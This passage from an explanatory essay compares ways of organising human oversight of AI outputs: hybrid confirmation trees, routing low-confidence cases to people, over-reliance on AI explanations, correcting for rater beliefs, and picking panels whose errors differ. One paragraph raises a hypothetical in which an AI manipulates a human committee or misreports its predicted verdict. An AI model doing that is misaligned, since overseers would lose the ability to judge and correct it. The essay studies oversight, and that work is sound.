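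The 2026 regulation also weakened a broader duty concerning staff who work with AI. Organizations previously had to ensure that these staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

Article 26 doesn't define competence or provide a way to test it. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should maintain their skills once AI does the routine work. An employer could use work-sample test results as evidence of competence, but the article doesn't require such a test. The article applies to organizations that use high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover most raters who grade answers to train a developer's models.

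## Combining several overseers

An employer who has chosen good overseers still has to decide what each of them sees and whose verdict counts. Two people who read an AI system's answer before judging a case may both adopt its mistake, but a disagreement can reveal the mistake if they judge the case first. A good arrangement might therefore partly make up for people's difficulty in telling right advice from wrong.

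### Judging without seeing the AI's answer

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system answer the same yes/no question, and neither sees the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person answers the question, also without AI advice, and their answer is final. So at least one person has always chosen the final answer independently.

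Berger and colleagues made the comparison on the same ten datasets as their analysis of how people respond to advice, with 1,229 people and 3,220 cases. They simulated the arrangement by taking answers that people had given without AI, forming every possible pair of people for each case, and calculating how often the tree would have been right. The tree was more accurate than a person with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points in a pooled analysis. In 16 further comparisons, the advised people also saw some form of AI explanation. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

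The tree's advantage comes from how it settles disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases.

| | AI right, first person wrong | AI wrong, first person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Advised person ends up right | 34% | 80% |
| Second person is right | 71% | 47% |

When the AI was right, the second person chose its answer about twice as often as an advised person switched to it, which by a rough calculation adds 7.8 points to overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the tree lost 4.3 points because advised people mostly kept their own correct answers. The second person was right in only 47% of those cases, which suggests that people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard.

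The tree also needs more labor because 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, went to a second person. Some of its advantage may therefore come from consulting someone else rather than from withholding the AI's answer.

Who breaks the tie matters a lot. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. People in the bottom third finished 17 points above their accuracy with AI advice when someone from the top third broke the ties, but 1 point below it when the tiebreaker came from the bottom third. People in the top third finished 5.6 points above and 2.9 points below, respectively. These differences are larger than the average gain from the arrangement, so the choice of overseers seems to matter at least as much. However, the differences are probably inflated, because the researchers ranked people using the same answers from which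 they built the tree, so some of the "top" tiebreakers were lucky. Still, a hospital could reasonably have junior doctors read every scan and save its senior doctors for the disagreements.

### Why independence does not close the capability gap

Suppose each person is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and all their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right with probability $ah$. They disagree with probability $a+h-2ah$, and the second person then gives the right answer with probability $h$. The tree's accuracy is therefore

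$$ah + h(a+h-2ah)$$

| Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 70% | 90% | 87% |
| 80% | 98% | 95% |
| 90% | 98% | 98.6% |

When people and the AI are each 70% accurate, the tree is more accurate than either, but when the AI is 90% accurate, the tree is three points less accurate than the AI alone. Withholding the AI's answer stops it from influencing people, but doesn't make them better at the task.

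The tree overrules the AI only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. This improves on the AI if

$$\frac{a}{1-a} < \left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2$$

Two people who are each right 70% of the time can improve on an AI whose accuracy is at most about 84%. To improve on one that is right 98% of the time, like the physics agent, each person would have to be right more than 87.5% of the time. A physicist from another specialty would be far less accurate than that, and the required accuracy is even higher if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

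Taking advice works better than the tree when people are much weaker than the AI. In the hotel review dataset, where people alone were barely better than chance, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of 69%, compared with 87% for the AI. People who saw the AI's verdict and a statement of its accuracy were about 6 percentage points more accurate than the tree.

The tree is also an alternative to an all-human panel. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared it with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and reduced the cost of decisions by 28% to 44%. If each person and the AI are right 70% of the time and err independently, both methods reach 78% accuracy, but the tree needs an average of 1.42 people per case, compared with 2.42 for a vote that stops as soon as two people agree.

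Shared mistakes reduce these gains. If the second person always gives the same answer as the first, the tree is no more accurate than one person. In their mathematical analysis, Berger and colleagues found that when everyone's decisions are highly correlated, the tree can't outperform both the AI and the human vote.

### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

Another way to divide the work is to accept the AI's verdict when it is confident and ask people about the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged the same sentences. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

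The AI's verdict was final when its confidence was above 0.62. This left 280 sentences for people, who were more accurate than the AI on those.

| Who gave the verdict | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with evidence from the AI | 91.3% | 84.5% |

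The first combination corrected about 30 more sentences than it spoiled. Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

The last row needs more caution because many of those raters, who saw web pages and quotations that the AI had found, had also practiced in earlier experiments. When the researchers later repeated the task with experienced raters, individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority vote with the AI gave 90.3%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

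### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

Jain and colleagues first compared nine kinds of help with no help, using different raters for each. On low-confidence sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. Where the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

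Raters who saw the AI's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning were even more accurate where the AI was right, at 84% to 86%. But where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing the verdict with a confidence score had the same effect, even without the reasoning. Showing the verdict alone also lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong, but not significantly. Practice did not prevent this problem. Among experienced raters, seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced overall accuracy on the low-confidence sentences.

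One group of raters saw the AI argue for both possible verdicts, much like a one-round debate. This didn't help them when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that these raters had about twice as much text to read as any other group, so they may have ignored it.

Evidence alone probably worked better because raters still had to reach their own conclusion. An overseer can use a quotation the AI found even if the AI misinterpreted it. The approach depends on people being able to interpret the evidence, which is easier for a factual sentence than for a long mathematical argument.

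### Tests on other tasks

Later studies found it harder to improve on the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on subjects ranging from science to detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and dividing the questions between it and people raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was little help in identifying these questions because it was similar for right and wrong answers.

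Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. A majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The majority was right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, so people had more errors to correct than they would with a nearly perfect system.

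None of their rules for choosing between people and AI consistently came close to that ceiling. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of people and AI alone.

With help from the AI, people's mistakes also became more like its own. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested separately, the raters' majority vote fell from 36.7% correct without help to 20.6% with it. On questions Sonnet got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed a large loss of corrections. The researchers did not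 design the comparison to establish cause, but they saw a similar pattern when raters reviewed and completed parts of Gemini's work.

### Could the AI predict the panel's verdict?

As AI systems improve, people may have fewer errors to correct. Jain and colleagues argue that people will still have to take part, partly because human values change and an AI can't work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

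A critic might reply that, before an important decision, a capable AI could predict a human committee's verdict on its proposal and treat the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, an actual meeting adds nothing, and it might even be worse because the AI could manipulate a real committee. The critic might add that people are inconsistent, so developers should look for an account of human values that allows for disagreement instead of trying to make raters more accurate.

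Developers already do something similar when they train AI systems on predicted human ratings, and the reply is persuasive for routine decisions. But people can only check the predictions' accuracy by comparing them with real verdicts, which are scarcest in new situations. People would also have to trust the AI to report its prediction honestly, which is a poor assumption if the committee's job is to decide whether the AI is trustworthy.

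An accurately predicted verdict can still be wrong. If a panel would miss a flaw in some computer code, an accurate prediction of its verdict would leave the flaw undetected too. On factual questions, an AI that could tell when people would rightly correct it could make those corrections itself, so people add accuracy only where the AI can't tell.

### Correcting for what raters believe

Developers can also try to correct for raters' mistakes after collecting their verdicts. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding it. If the developers had known what the raters believed, they could have credited the reward to grasping instead of hovering.

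Lang and Forré turn this idea into a mathematical model. Let $r_k$ be the value a rater places on feature $k$, such as a successful grasp, and let $b_k$ be how strongly the rater believes it is present. In a simplified notation, the rater's score is

$$\sum_k b_k r_k$$

If developers know the beliefs and have scores for enough different outputs, they can solve for the values. They can then replace $b_k$ with $x_k$, the extent to which each feature is actually present, and calculate the score the rater would have given with correct beliefs.

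Suppose a rater gives working code a 2, but gives it a −3 if they notice a security flaw. The flaw therefore lowers their score by 5. If they miss the same flaw in another working program and give it a 2, the corrected score is −3.

This works only if the rater notices the flaw at least once. If they never do, $b_k$ for security flaws is always zero, and their scores are the same whether they hate flaws or like them. Lang and Forré give a similar example and show that adding one program whose flaw the rater notices removes the ambiguity. In a panel, a colleague who notices flaws could supply the missing information if the raters agree about how bad flaws are.

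The main difficulty is finding out what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model to approximate people's concepts and beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. Developers also need to know which features are really present, so the method can't reveal a flaw that no person or tool has found.

### Choosing a panel for different mistakes

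Most of these methods work better when overseers make different mistakes, so an employer choosing a panel should ask what each candidate would add to the people already on it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes using experts from separate fields who can say that an option is wrong even if they don't know which one is right. On a question with four options, three specialists find the answer if each rules out a different option, but they leave three possibilities if they all rule out the same one.

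In an invented example, Fay, Gus and Hana review the same AI answers, which contain 100 deliberately planted errors. Fay has the best individual score, so the employer hires her first and wants to add one more person. An answer goes to a specialist if either panel member objects to it.

| | Errors caught alone | Of those, errors that Fay missed | Errors caught in a panel with Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
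| Gus | 55 | 5 | 65 |
| Hana | 40 | 25 | 85 |

Fay catches 60 errors alone. Gus scores higher than Hana but mostly catches the same errors as Fay, so Hana is the better addition even though she misses more than half of the errors.

Hana may also add more false alarms than Gus. Suppose Fay and Gus together object to 6% of right answers, and Fay and Hana to 9%. Among 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, Fay and Hana would catch 170 errors, compared with 130 for Fay and Gus, but would also send about 290 more right answers to the specialist. Hana is worth choosing if catching one more error justifies about seven unnecessary reviews.

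Overseers who make different mistakes also need to be individually competent. Someone who rejected 40% of answers at random would catch about 16 errors that Fay missed, but if Fay alone objected to 5% of right answers, the panel would object to about 43%. The employer should first use individual tests to exclude candidates who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, then compare the errors of those who remain.

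The panel also needs a rule that preserves objections that only one member raises. Suppose the employer hires all three people, and Gus also catches the 15 errors that Fay and Hana both catch. If any objection sends an answer to the specialist, the panel catches 90 errors. If a majority must object, the panel catches only 50, fewer than Fay alone, because the other two outvote Hana on every error that only she notices.

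Shi and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Sonnet and Gemini were each slightly more accurate than the human majority vote across all the questions, but the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. On the questions held back for testing, at least one of the two models was right 74.9% of the time. When either model was paired with people instead, at least one of the pair was right between 78.1% and 79.1% of the time. Adding people to one model was therefore more useful than adding the other model, although nobody has found a reliable way to tell which member of the pair to believe.

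To measure overlap, an employer has to give every candidate the same seeded errors and record which ones each person catches, not just how many. With many candidates, some pairs will seem to complement each other by luck, so the employer should test the chosen panel again on new errors.
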